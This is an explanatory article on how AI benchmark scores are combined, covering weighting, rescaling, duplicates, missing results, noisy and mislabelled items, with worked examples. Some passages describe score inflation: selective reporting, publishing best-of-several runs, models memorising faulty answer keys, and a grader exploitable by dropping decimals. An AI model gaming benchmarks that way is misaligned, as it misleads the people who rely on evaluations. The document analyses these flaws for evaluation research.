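# How aggregation choices in benchmark scoring shape what AI models are optimised for

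## How many test items become one score

An AI benchmark is a standard test for AI models. It has a fixed set of questions or jobs, a fixed way of marking the answers and, usually, one final score. Each question or job that gets its own result is an item. A task is a named group of items that share a score, such as one subject of an exam, and a suite is a collection of tasks. A benchmark that stands alone in one place can be a single task in a larger suite elsewhere. For example, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, has 57 subjects, including anatomy and abstract algebra, but they share one column on a leaderboard that combines several benchmarks.

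The raw results of any test form a table with models as rows and items as columns. Each cell holds one model's result on one item, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, though some tests give partial credit. Fifty models on a test of 1,000 items produce 50,000 cells, which almost nobody reads. People instead share a composite score for each model, a single number that combines its results. The aggregation rule is the procedure for computing this score.

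Combining test items into one score loses a good deal of information. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare publishing only benchmark-level scores to publishing an exam average and withholding the results on each question. Their example is MMLU, where average accuracy has kept climbing. From the average alone, nobody can tell whether the models improved, the questions became too easy to distinguish between them, or the models had already seen the questions in training.

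### Four decisions

Anyone who builds a composite score has to decide which items to include, how to scale each result, how much weight to give it, and how to combine the results. People who rank countries have faced the same choices for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for indices of things like competitiveness or sustainable development, covers all four choices and describes weights as "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them.

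Whether to include an item at all is the crudest of these choices, because an excluded item has a weight of zero. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models that the company Hugging Face launched in 2023, once included DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. In a discussion thread titled *Feature suggestion*, a user complained that DROP scores varied so widely that this one benchmark could overturn the overall ranking. The maintainers investigated and removed DROP, which changed the models' average scores without any change to the models themselves.

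Scaling matters because the same raw score can mean different things on different tests. A model that guesses gets about 50% on two-option questions and close to 0% on questions that require a written answer. In June 2024 Hugging Face relaunched its leaderboard with scores that count guessing as zero. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the formula, which subtracts the chance score from the raw score, divides by the difference between a perfect score and the chance score, and sets anything below chance to zero. A score of 60% on a four-option test, where chance is 25%, becomes (60 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 47%.

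Rescaling scores so that chance counts as zero can reverse a ranking. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives an example with two models and two very hard tests. Model A gets 0 on a written test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B gets 10 and 40. On raw averages, A leads by 26 to 25. After rescaling, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0, so B leads by 5 to 2. Hugging Face noted that rescaling amounts to changing the weight of each benchmark. On a two-option test, each raw point above chance counts double after rescaling.

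Then come the weights themselves. Let y1 to ym be a model's results on m items and v1 to vm the weights. The usual composite is the linear score:

s = v1·y1 + v2·y2 + ... + vm·ym

If the weights add up to 1, each v is an item's nominal weight, the share of the composite that the rule gives it. Its effective weight, the share of the differences between models that it accounts for, may be quite different. The formula also shows how much a developer that wants its model to rank well gains from progress, since each unit of improvement on item j raises s by vj.

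Plain averaging gives each of m items a weight of 1/m. On a test of 1,000 items, each right answer is worth a tenth of a percentage point, whether the question concerns the capital of Peru or the safe dose of a drug. Equal weights are still a choice. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), who analyse this linear score in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, observe that uniform averaging implicitly makes every item equally valuable. The OECD had said much the same of country indices, where equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'", and added that equal weights can disguise a lack of evidence for other weights or of agreement on them. Equal weights are easy to explain and hard to rig. These are reasons to use them when nobody can agree on anything better, but they don't show that the items matter equally.

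The last decision is how to combine the weighted results. A sum lets strength on one task offset weakness on another at a constant rate, so a model that scores 90 and 10 on two tasks has the same average as a model that scores 50 on both. A geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, gives the first model 30 and the second 50. It also makes improvement on the weaker task count for more. One more point on either task adds half a point to the first model's ordinary average, but under the geometric mean a point on the weak task adds about 1.5 and a point on the strong task less than 0.2. The OECD made the same point about governments, which have more reason to work on their worst areas when an index uses a geometric mean. Other rules use only each model's rank on each task and ignore the size of the gaps between scores.

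### Counting items or counting tasks

Tasks rarely have the same number of items, so a benchmark can weight either items or tasks equally. The micro-average is the mean over all items, which gives larger tasks more influence. The macro-average is the mean over task scores, which gives every task the same influence. The invented results below are for two models tested on an exam with a long history section and a short chemistry section.

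| | History (400 items) | Chemistry (100 items) | Micro-average | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 320 right (80%) | 40 right (40%) | 72% | 60% |
| Model B | 280 right (70%) | 60 right (60%) | 68% | 65% |

Model A wins by four points on the micro-average and loses by five on the macro-average, on the same answers. Both scores are linear and differ only in how they weight the items. The micro-average gives each of the 500 items a weight of 1/500. The macro-average gives each history item 1/800 and each chemistry item 1/200, so one chemistry item counts as much as four history items.

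Suppose A's developer has the resources to teach it ten more right answers. Under the micro-average, these add two points whichever section they are in, so it makes sense to look for the ten that are easiest to teach. Under the macro-average, ten more in chemistry add five points and ten more in history add 1.25. This gives the developer a reason to favour chemistry because its section is shorter, though nobody has argued that chemistry is more important than history.

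A software default often determines which average is used. The widely used testing tool lm-evaluation-harness takes the micro-average unless the user changes one setting from "true" to "false", according to its documentation page *Groups & Benchmarks*. MMLU uses the micro-average, so a subject with 200 questions has four times the influence of a subject with 50. The same ambiguity arises when tasks are grouped into categories. If five reading tasks and one translation task are averaged task by task, reading gets five-sixths of the weight in the composite score.

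The choice caused a short public dispute on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose main table had a column headed "Average". In *Average Column*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, DaytonaPhil called the column "statistically invalid" and wanted it removed. The maintainers agreed that the datasets differed in size but said they wanted to average across capabilities, "seeing each task as a unique block". They kept the column and closed the thread.

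DaytonaPhil gave no argument, and the maintainers evidently took the complaint to be about unequal sample sizes. Their answer holds up on that point, because a macro-average is well defined and larger datasets need not count for more. But there is no statistical reason to weight benchmarks equally either. A capability counts towards the score only because someone put a benchmark for it on the list, and adding a second mathematics benchmark would make mathematics count twice. Someone with a particular purpose might also want different weights. In the *Feature suggestion* thread, one person who used language models for creative writing cared most about two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and asked for a way to sort the table by personal preference.

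### Who uses the number

By the time the leaderboard was relaunched, Hugging Face had counted more than two million visitors to it in ten months. It has since closed, with over 11,000 models evaluated, and Hugging Face lists it among its archived projects. Composite scores of the same kind are still used at three points in a model's life.

Benchmark scores are first used during training, out of public view. Developers have to choose their training data before the expensive run begins, commonly by training small models on several candidate mixtures and comparing the scores. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, a laboratory of Abu Dhabi's AI university, describes a version of this in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on six openly released language models. The team chose its data mixture using predicted benchmark scores for full-scale training, and the result was heavy in web text.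 Four of the models then trained on 22 trillion tokens (word fragments) each, a scale that makes a data choice expensive to undo.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its own open models, describes a purpose-built suite of development benchmarks, grouped into clusters such as mathematics, code and science questions, with a macro-average taken within each. To form the clusters, the institute collected about 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 outside models, grouped tasks that ranked the models similarly, then moved a few tasks by hand. It left one benchmark, CruxEval, out of the average because the scores were too noisy, although it described the ability CruxEval measures, predicting the inputs and outputs of code, as relevant and unique. The exclusion makes sense for anyone who needs a steady signal, but it also means that if a data mixture improves this ability, the average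 does not count the gain.

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian language models, which differed only in their training data, under two reasonable-looking setups. One setup rescaled scores relative to the level expected from guessing and averaged over categories of tasks. The other rescaled each task's scores by their mean and spread and averaged over individual tasks. The two rankings were largely the reverse of each other, disagreeing on 12 of the 15 possible pairs of models (a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 would be a complete reversal). The corpus that came first under one setup came last under the other, so a developer who picked the winner would have trained on different data depending on the setup. However, the setups also differed in how they posed the questions and marked the answers, and the comparison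 does not isolate the effect of aggregation.

The most visible use of benchmark scores is in launch announcements, where a developer publishes a table of its model's scores beside those of rivals and decides which benchmarks to include. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks. Only about a tenth of the possible pairings of version and benchmark had a score, or roughly 15 benchmarks per version. Some gaps are unavoidable, since a model may be older than the benchmark, but others leave developers room to choose the benchmarks on which their models appear.

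Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* says that people commonly consult leaderboards to find the best model for a specific use. An overall average serves these buyers and other users poorly, and Hugging Face advised readers to look at the columns closest to their needs. Jiang and colleagues describe evaluations as the primary evidence for deploying AI systems in high-stakes fields.

Many decisions depend on the score, so developers have good reason to raise it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Sometimes this happens because developers game the test. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI had adjusted the test in a way that was perhaps defensible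 but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

The law applies even without such conduct. A developer that honestly spends its next month on whatever raises the composite fastest will still drift towards what the weights reward, as A's developer did with chemistry. Haupt and colleagues, who build an economic model of this response, cite earlier findings of the same drift in schools that teach to the test, hospitals paid by performance and police statistics. The Allen Institute kept four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, out of its development suite so that it could check whether *Olmo 3* had improved on tests that had not guided its choices.

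## How item counts, duplicates, score ranges and missing results set the real weights

Equal nominal weights rarely give tasks equal influence over a ranking. A task can count for more than the others because it has more items, because models' scores on it differ more, or because the suite contains another task very similar to it. If some developers don't report a result for a task, it can also count towards one model's score and not another's.

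### Large tasks and small ones

MMLU's 57 subjects vary greatly in their number of questions. EvalScope's *MMLU*, a page in a testing tool's manual, lists the count for each. The table compares four subjects under the micro-average, which MMLU uses, and a macro-average over subjects.

| Subject | Items | Weight in micro-average | Weight in macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9% | 1.75% |
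| Moral scenarios | 895 | 6.4% | 1.75% |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 1.9% | 1.75% |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 0.7% | 1.75% |

Ten MMLU subjects, including abstract algebra and computer security, have 100 questions each, and together they count for less than professional law. A developer that raises its model's accuracy in professional law by ten points gains 1.1 points on MMLU, while the same improvement in medical genetics adds 0.07.

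SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, is even more lopsided. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half come from the web framework Django, and *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) puts Django's share at 46%. The five largest projects supply over 80% of the problems and the five smallest about 8%. A model that could repair only Django could therefore score up to 46%, compared with up to about 8% for one that could repair only the five smallest projects.

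A macro-average over projects would give each project 8.3% of the weight, but it would not balance the kinds of work. Brand and Denain cite an analysis by Amazon in which 87% of the problems were bug fixes, 9% were requests for new features and 4% were reorganisations of existing code. The benchmark's annotators estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Items can be grouped in many ways, and a macro-average gives equal weight only to the groups chosen for it.

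Unequal counts distort an average only if performance is uneven. A model that gets 70% in every subject has an MMLU score of 70% under any weights. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, proposed a measure of evenness called Harmony and computed it for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They first split each benchmark into groups of similar items, treating two items as similar if the model spreads its probability over the possible answers in much the same way on both. They then compared the model's accuracy in each group, a_i, with its overall accuracy, μ. A group with a share w_i of the items gets an adjusted share p_i, proportional to

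w_i · exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

where b controls how fast a group's share shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the overall figure. Harmony is the entropy of the adjusted shares, −Σ p_i·log p_i, divided by the highest value it could have with that number of groups. It is 1 if the adjusted shares are all equal and close to 0 if one group has nearly everything.

In ARC-Easy, a test of school science, questions on biology far outnumbered those on physics, chemistry, geography and environmental science. A model that is good at biology can therefore outscore a better all-round model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also removed items that closely resembled others, and accuracy shifted significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony but not on those with high Harmony. However, they removed more items from the low-Harmony benchmarks, up to half, which may explain part of the difference.

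Harmony also doesn't reliably show whether a model performs evenly across groups. If a benchmark has two groups of equal size and a model gets 90% on one and 50% on the other, both groups are 20 points from the average, so their adjusted shares are equal and Harmony is at its maximum of 1. If the model is equally accurate on two groups that hold 90% and 10% of the items, Harmony is only 0.47, even though reweighting the groups would not change the score.

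An average can also hide changes during training. As two OLMo 2 models trained on more text, their Harmony dipped and then rose steadily, while their average accuracy barely improved.

### Tasks on which scores spread out

Even with equal item counts, a task has little influence on the ranking if all models score about the same on it. Effective weight captures this. For a task j with nominal weight v_j and scores y_j, in a composite s, it is

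v_j · Cov(y_j, s) / Var(s)

Var(s) is the variance of the composite, which measures how far apart the models' composite scores are. Cov(y_j, s) is the covariance between task and composite, which is large if scores on the task vary widely and rise with the composite. Because the composite is the weighted sum of the task scores, its variance is the weighted sum of these covariances, so the effective weights add up to 1. A task's effective weight can be negative if models that do well on it tend to do badly overall.

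Suppose two uncorrelated tasks each have a nominal weight of one half, and scores across models have a standard deviation of 1 point on the first task and 15 points on the second. The variance of the composite is (½)² × 1² + (½)² × 15² = 0.25 + 56.25 = 56.5. The second task accounts for 56.25 of this, or 99.6% of the variance. Removing the first task would hardly change the ranking, even if it tested drug safety.

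A developer still gains half a point on the composite for each extra point on either task. But moving from the average to one standard deviation above it adds 7.5 points to the composite on the second task and only half a point on the first. Which task is better to work on depends on how much effort the gains take.

Effective weights also depend on which models are being compared. A simple reading test may separate small models from large ones very well but add almost nothing to the differences in overall score among the leading models, if they all get nearly everything right.

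Rescaling against chance, which Hugging Face adopted for its second leaderboard, changes the spread of scores. If guessing earns a share c of the marks, rescaling multiplies every gap between models that score above chance by 1/(1 − c). The multiplier is 2 for two-option questions, 1.33 for four-option questions and 1 for written answers. Suppose scores on a two-option test and a written test are uncorrelated, and each set has a standard deviation of 10 points. Rescaling doubles the two-option test's standard deviation to 20 points, which raises its effective weight from 50% to 80%.

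The multiplier used in rescaling depends only on a benchmark's chance score, so a very hard test with written answers gets no extra weight. A model that climbs from below chance to exactly chance gets no credit for the improvement. Alina Lozovskaia, one of the leaderboard's maintainers, described the effect differently in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024), saying that rescaling gives more weight to harder benchmarks, on which models perform close to chance.

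The chance score can vary even within a benchmark. MuSR, a reasoning test, has murder mysteries with two options, object-placement questions with five and team-allocation questions with three. Hugging Face rescales each part separately before averaging them. In the leaderboard forum thread *How the scores are calculated*, csabakecskemeti asked about a model that had scored 52.8%, 30.1% and 22.0% on the three parts. A maintainer replied that the MuSR score is the average of the rescaled scores, but then averaged the raw ones and got 35%. By the documented formula, the rescaled scores are 5.6, 12.6 and 0, which average about 6.

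Dividing each task's scores by their standard deviation evens out influence more directly. It gives the two tasks with spreads of 1 and 15 points an effective weight of 50% each. However, as Qian and colleagues point out, the results no longer have an absolute meaning. They also change when someone adds a model to the pool. A one-point gap on the first task counts as much as a 15-point gap on the second, even if the one-point gap is due to chance.

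Rules other than the plain average also give scores unequal influence. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that handle both images and text, combines seven scores with a harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. It uses "effective weight" in a different sense, to mean each score's share of the composite's sensitivity to small improvements. Under a harmonic mean, this share is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the score, so an ability on which a model scores 30 gets four times the weight of one on which it scores 60.

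All seven abilities have a nominal weight of 14%, but two of them had average effective weights of 29% and 26% across 42 models. The ability with the most weight also differed between models. Developers working towards the same composite would therefore have different priorities, each starting with its own model's weakest ability, which was the purpose of the rule.

### Counting the same ability twice

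Suppose a suite has one mathematics task and one translation task, and somebody splits the mathematics task into two similar halves without changing the questions. Under equal weighting, the nominal weight of mathematics rises from a half to two-thirds. Its effective weight can rise further. If scores on mathematics and translation are uncorrelated and equally spread, and the two halves rank models identically, mathematics goes from 50% to 80% of the variance in the overall score.

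Real suites contain overlaps of this kind. *BenchScope* (2026) found that scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro, two of the six benchmarks in the second Open LLM Leaderboard, had a correlation of 0.96 across models. Removing MMLU-Pro reversed the order of fewer than 3% of model pairs, but the leader dropped to fourth and 1,477 models moved more than 100 ranks. The original leader ranked only 441st out of 4,576 on MATH, another of the six.

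Two benchmarks can have a correlation of 0.96 without testing the same ability. Strong models tend to beat weak ones at almost everything, so most tests correlate when the pool includes both. Two benchmarks may rank thousands of models similarly but still rank the best ten differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its own overall index, and cautions that such figures depend on the range of models.

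Items within a single benchmark can also overlap. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) grouped items by which models got them right, then recalculated accuracy using only representative items from each group. It also tried weighting each item by its distance from the others. Some models' rankings changed by as many as five places.

### An index that estimates its own weights

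The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, replaces averaging with a statistical model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that each AI model m has a single capability C_m, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b·(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

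Ho and colleagues had to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope using only the scores, of which they had 1,324 for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They started with equal capabilities, equal difficulties and equal slopes, then adjusted them all to minimise the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a penalty for extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to 1.

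Epoch AI's current index uses a Bayesian method to estimate a range of plausible values for each model. Its scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores against chance and, where it knows how many items are faulty, against the highest achievable score. It found errors in 43% of the items in the first version of FrontierMath's three lower tiers, so a raw score of 57% there counts as 100%.

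Some benchmarks influence this index more than others, although nobody chooses the weights. A benchmark provides a lot of information about a model's capability when its curve is steep and its difficulty is close to the model's level. It provides little when it is far too easy or too hard, because the curve is nearly flat there. The current version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight. The number of items has no direct effect, since MMLU's 14,042 questions enter as one score per model, just as a test of 50 questions would.

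This leaves the index open to duplicates. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, even though the answers would be the same. They propose fitting the model to individual questions, but many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. The Bayesian version still treats each benchmark as separate evidence, so it should have much the same problem.

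Giving extra weight to one kind of task would affect developers differently. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Adding coding benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified would therefore tend to raise Claude models in the index relative to Gemini models.

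Epoch AI removes one overlap by hand, counting only the newer version of a FrontierMath benchmark when a model has results on both. But its list also includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. Each benchmark in a related pair can add information, so keeping only one could lose some of it.

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin try to keep the information from similar benchmarks while limiting their influence. They fit a curve for each benchmark, much as Epoch AI does, and give less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions resemble those of many others. They add up a benchmark's similarity to every entry on the list, including itself, and make its weight proportional to 1 divided by that total. A benchmark unlike any other has a total of 1. If the list contains it five times, each entry has a total of 5 and gets a fifth of the weight that a single entry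 would have had.

Researchers tested the effect of duplicates using eight benchmarks from their collection of developer-reported scores. For each benchmark, they added four exact copies and recalculated the ranking of all 354 model versions. Models moved by an average of 5.9 places with a simple average of standardised scores, 1.9 places with fitted curves and equal weights, and 0.6 places with the similarity weights. When the researchers reworded the copies' descriptions, the average movement with similarity weights rose to about 1 place. Some models still moved much further, by up to 44 places with exact copies.

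The similarity weights made the ranking more stable but not clearly more accurate. Lin and Lin tested how well rankings predicted results on held-out benchmarks. Using the full collection instead of ten selected benchmarks raised the average rank correlation from 0.765 to 0.802 with similarity weights and to 0.799 with equal weights, so most of the gain came from the extra benchmarks. In a separate simulation, fresh measurements of the same ability reduced the error in estimated ability, but exact copies did not.

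### Results that are missing

In practice, many models lack scores on some tasks, and a simple average then rewards developers for leaving out low scores. Suppose model A would score 90, 80, 70 and 40 on four tasks, for an average of 70, while model B scores 85, 80, 75 and 60, for an average of 75. If A's developer leaves out the 40, A's average rises to 80, above B's. If B's developer then leaves out the 60, B also averages 80, and readers can't see that both models are weak on the fourth task.

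Leaving out a score below a model's average raises that average. The missing task has a weight of zero for that model, and the remaining tasks count for more. Counting missing results as zero would remove the incentive to hide them, but it would also penalise models that are older than the benchmark or that nobody has paid to test. Comparing models only on tasks they share avoids that penalty, but hiding a bad score can still help. If A's developer leaves out its score of 40 and B's results are complete, the comparison covers only the first three tasks and the models tie at 80, although B leads when all four count. In a collection as sparse as Lin and Lin's, comparing only shared tasks would also discard most of the evidence.

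Fitted curves help because they take difficulty into account. Leaving out a hard benchmark doesn't in itself raise a model's estimate, but leaving out one on which the model does worse than its other results predict still can. On Epoch AI's scale, the curve predicts a score of about 72% on ARC-AGI for a model at 150 and 48% for a model at 145. If a model whose other results put it at 150 scored 48%, including that score would lower its estimate.

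When results are missing, correcting for duplicates can also introduce a new distortion. Lin and Lin repeated their copying test with copies that had scores for only some of the models scored on the original. The table gives the average number of places models moved.

| Share of models with scores on the copies | Equal weights | Similarity weights |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
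| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 |

At 25%, down-weighting did slightly more harm than leaving the duplicates alone. When a test has four copies, down-weighting gives the original and each copy a fifth of the weight. The ability then counts at full weight for a model with scores on all five, but at only a fifth of that for a model with a score only on the original, because other developers reported more versions of the test.

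Such gaps are common. Only about 36% of the models with a score on a typical benchmark in the collection also had one on the benchmark with the most similar description. Lin and Lin therefore calculated the weights separately for each model, counting only the benchmarks on which it had a score. At 25% coverage, this cut the average movement to 0.15 places, and it beat equal weights in all 88 scenarios they tried. It also helped in a more natural case, where outside testers had rerun thirteen of the benchmarks. Including the new results raised those benchmarks' share of the weight from 34% to 44% under equal weighting, but only to 36% under the revised rule.

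Weighting cannot recover a bad score that a developer has withheld. Lin and Lin hid some of the scores in BIG-bench, an older collection of tasks with almost no missing scores, and made the chance of hiding each score depend on its value. The results got worse as this dependence grew stronger, with or without similarity weights.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results. It tries to reduce this bias by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results good or bad. It also requires at least four scores per model. Still, 14 of the 59 benchmarks in its index, including MMLU and HellaSwag, rely on scores reported by developers.

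## What easy, mislabelled and noisy items do to a score

Even with balanced weights and no missing results, a score can mislead because of the items themselves. Some items are so easy that every model passes them. Some have wrong or ambiguous answers, so a model gets the mark for agreeing with a mistake. On others, the same model passes on one run and fails on the next. A plain average gives them all the same nominal weight as a sound item.

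### Items that every model passes

An item that every model passes adds the same amount to every score. It cannot change the ranking, but it shrinks the gaps between scores. Suppose two models both pass 400 easy items, and one passes 60 of 100 hard items while the other passes 40. They are 20 points apart on the hard items but only 4 points apart on the whole test, at 92% and 88%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed the published results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 items. Each submission combines a model with the software that runs it as an agent. At least one submission differs from the rest on 468 of the items, but the leading submissions differ from each other on far fewer.

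| Submissions compared | Items all solve | Items none solve | Items that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

Most of the 285 items that all of the top ten systems solve are probably easy. Before any of these systems existed, human annotators estimated that 49% of those items would take under 15 minutes and none would take over four hours. They gave the same estimate of under 15 minutes to 14% of the 51 items that none of the ten solve, and some of that 14% may be faulty.

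Dropping the 336 items on which the top ten systems agree would make the percentage gaps between them about three times larger. It would add no evidence about which system is better, because the difference in the number of items any two systems pass would stay the same. It would also remove a safeguard against regressions. A developer gains nothing more from an item its model already passes, but it loses the mark if the next version fails that item.

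A harder replacement for a benchmark can also saturate quickly. MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder version of MMLU, but Jiang and colleagues found that a substantial share of its items were very easy for 72 models released after June 2024.

### How much of a lead is chance

The items in a benchmark are a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. If a model would pass a share p of all such questions, its score on n of them will vary around p with a standard error of

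√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 items (80%) and model B solves 390 (78%). The standard errors are 1.8 and 1.9 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points, so a 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −3 to +7 points. Two equally good models would score at least two points apart about 44% of the time.

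A more sensitive test compares the models item by item, since both faced the same items. Only the items that exactly one model solves can show which is better. Suppose A alone solves 35 and B alone solves 25. If the models were equally good, each of these 60 items would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. To reach the usual 5% threshold, A would have to win 39 of the 60, a lead of 3.6 points.

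Liu and colleagues applied this paired test to neighbouring entries in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified and could not separate any of the 29 pairs. The typical gap was a single item. The same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 items and a much wider range of scores. The test can separate some entries that are further apart in the Verified top thirty. Of the 435 possible pairs, 194 differ at the 5% threshold, and 41 still do after correction for multiple comparisons. The results support two or three rough groups, but not a ranking from 1 to 30.

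The standard error formula also assumes the items are independent. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from one project, Django, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Language models also generate text with some randomness, so their results change between runs. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, gave models four attempts at each question. On 116 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert-level knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 78.7% per attempt but solved 91.4% of the questions at least once. It therefore got at least 20 questions right on some attempts and wrong on others.

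Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 items on a 500-item test and always gets the same result on the other 400. Its score then has a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs. Averaging four runs halves this, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which items were chosen for the test. A developer that instead publishes the best of four runs gains about a point on average without improving the model.

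Real scores can move by more than that. Five combinations of model and agent software appear more than once on SWE-bench Verified, and scores for the same combination differ by a median of 5.4 points, although the software may have changed between submissions. The top thirty scores span only 8.8 points.

### Marks for agreeing with a mistake

Wrong answer keys matter most when models are good enough that only a few items separate them. A 500-item test with 25 wrong keys has 475 sound items. If model A gets 470 of those right and matches one wrong key, it scores 471. If model B gets 461 right and matches 12 wrong keys, it scores 473. B ranks higher even though it missed 14 sound items and A missed five. Wrong keys could not reverse the order of two models 50 sound items apart, because 25 keys can change the gap by at most 25 points.

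B might match a wrong answer key because it makes the same mistake as the question's author, or because it saw the answer in training. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found that in professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better. They suggest memorisation as a possible reason. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some of the coding benchmark's tests check for details that the instructions leave out, and that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass. Faulty items therefore give developers an extra reason to train on the benchmark.

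Audits keep finding such faults. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reviewed samples from 15 older benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and VQA v2.0 (questions about images). On most of the 15, label errors accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

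Newer benchmarks are no cleaner. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which it then also audited in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repair of the same benchmark in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults.

| Audit | Benchmark | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues | MMLU | 6.5% (estimate) |
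| Gema and colleagues | MMLU virology | 57% of sample |
| Vendrow and colleagues | GSM8K | 27 of 300 (9%) |
| Vendrow and colleagues | VQA v2.0 | 352 of 600 (59%) |
| Ansari and colleagues | HLE physics | at least 86 of 202 (43%) |
| OpenAI | SWE-Bench Pro | about 30% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | SWE-Bench Pro | 480 tasks (66%) |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a fault. The 66% for SWE-Bench Pro includes every task the engineers repaired or retired, some because their tests were too weak.

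Sometimes the question and the answer are fine but the marking is wrong. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) checked 100 GSM8K questions as marked on one public leaderboard and judged about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the marking. On one question, the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so a developer could raise its model's score by teaching the model to leave out the decimals. Stanford HAI's summary of this work, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), says that 5% of benchmarks could have serious flaws, but the paper's 5% refers to questions in GSM8K.

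### What happens to rankings after correction

Correcting a benchmark usually raises scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports average gains of 7 to 10 points for eight models, and 30 to 40 points on the faulty items. Ansari and colleagues examined 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks and blamed the model for only 19.

Corrections can also change rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second on GSM8K after revision. On PHYBench, one of the six physics benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of three models to first. It originally scored 26.5%, 20 points behind the leader, largely because the marking program rejected correct formulas written in a different form. After correction it scored 90.2%, against 89.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 87.6% for Claude Fable 5. With 87 questions left, a 0.3-point lead is too small to be meaningful, but the original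 20-point deficit was misleading. The audit may also have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol, since the experts checked only questions it had failed.

The most striking change in ranking on MMLU is weaker than it looks. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th to joint first with three others when Gema and colleagues counted only the sound questions. But the second ranking covers only ten models, and Llama was eighth among those ten in the first ranking. Only 43 sound questions remained, and the ten models' scores correspond to between 37 and 40 right answers.

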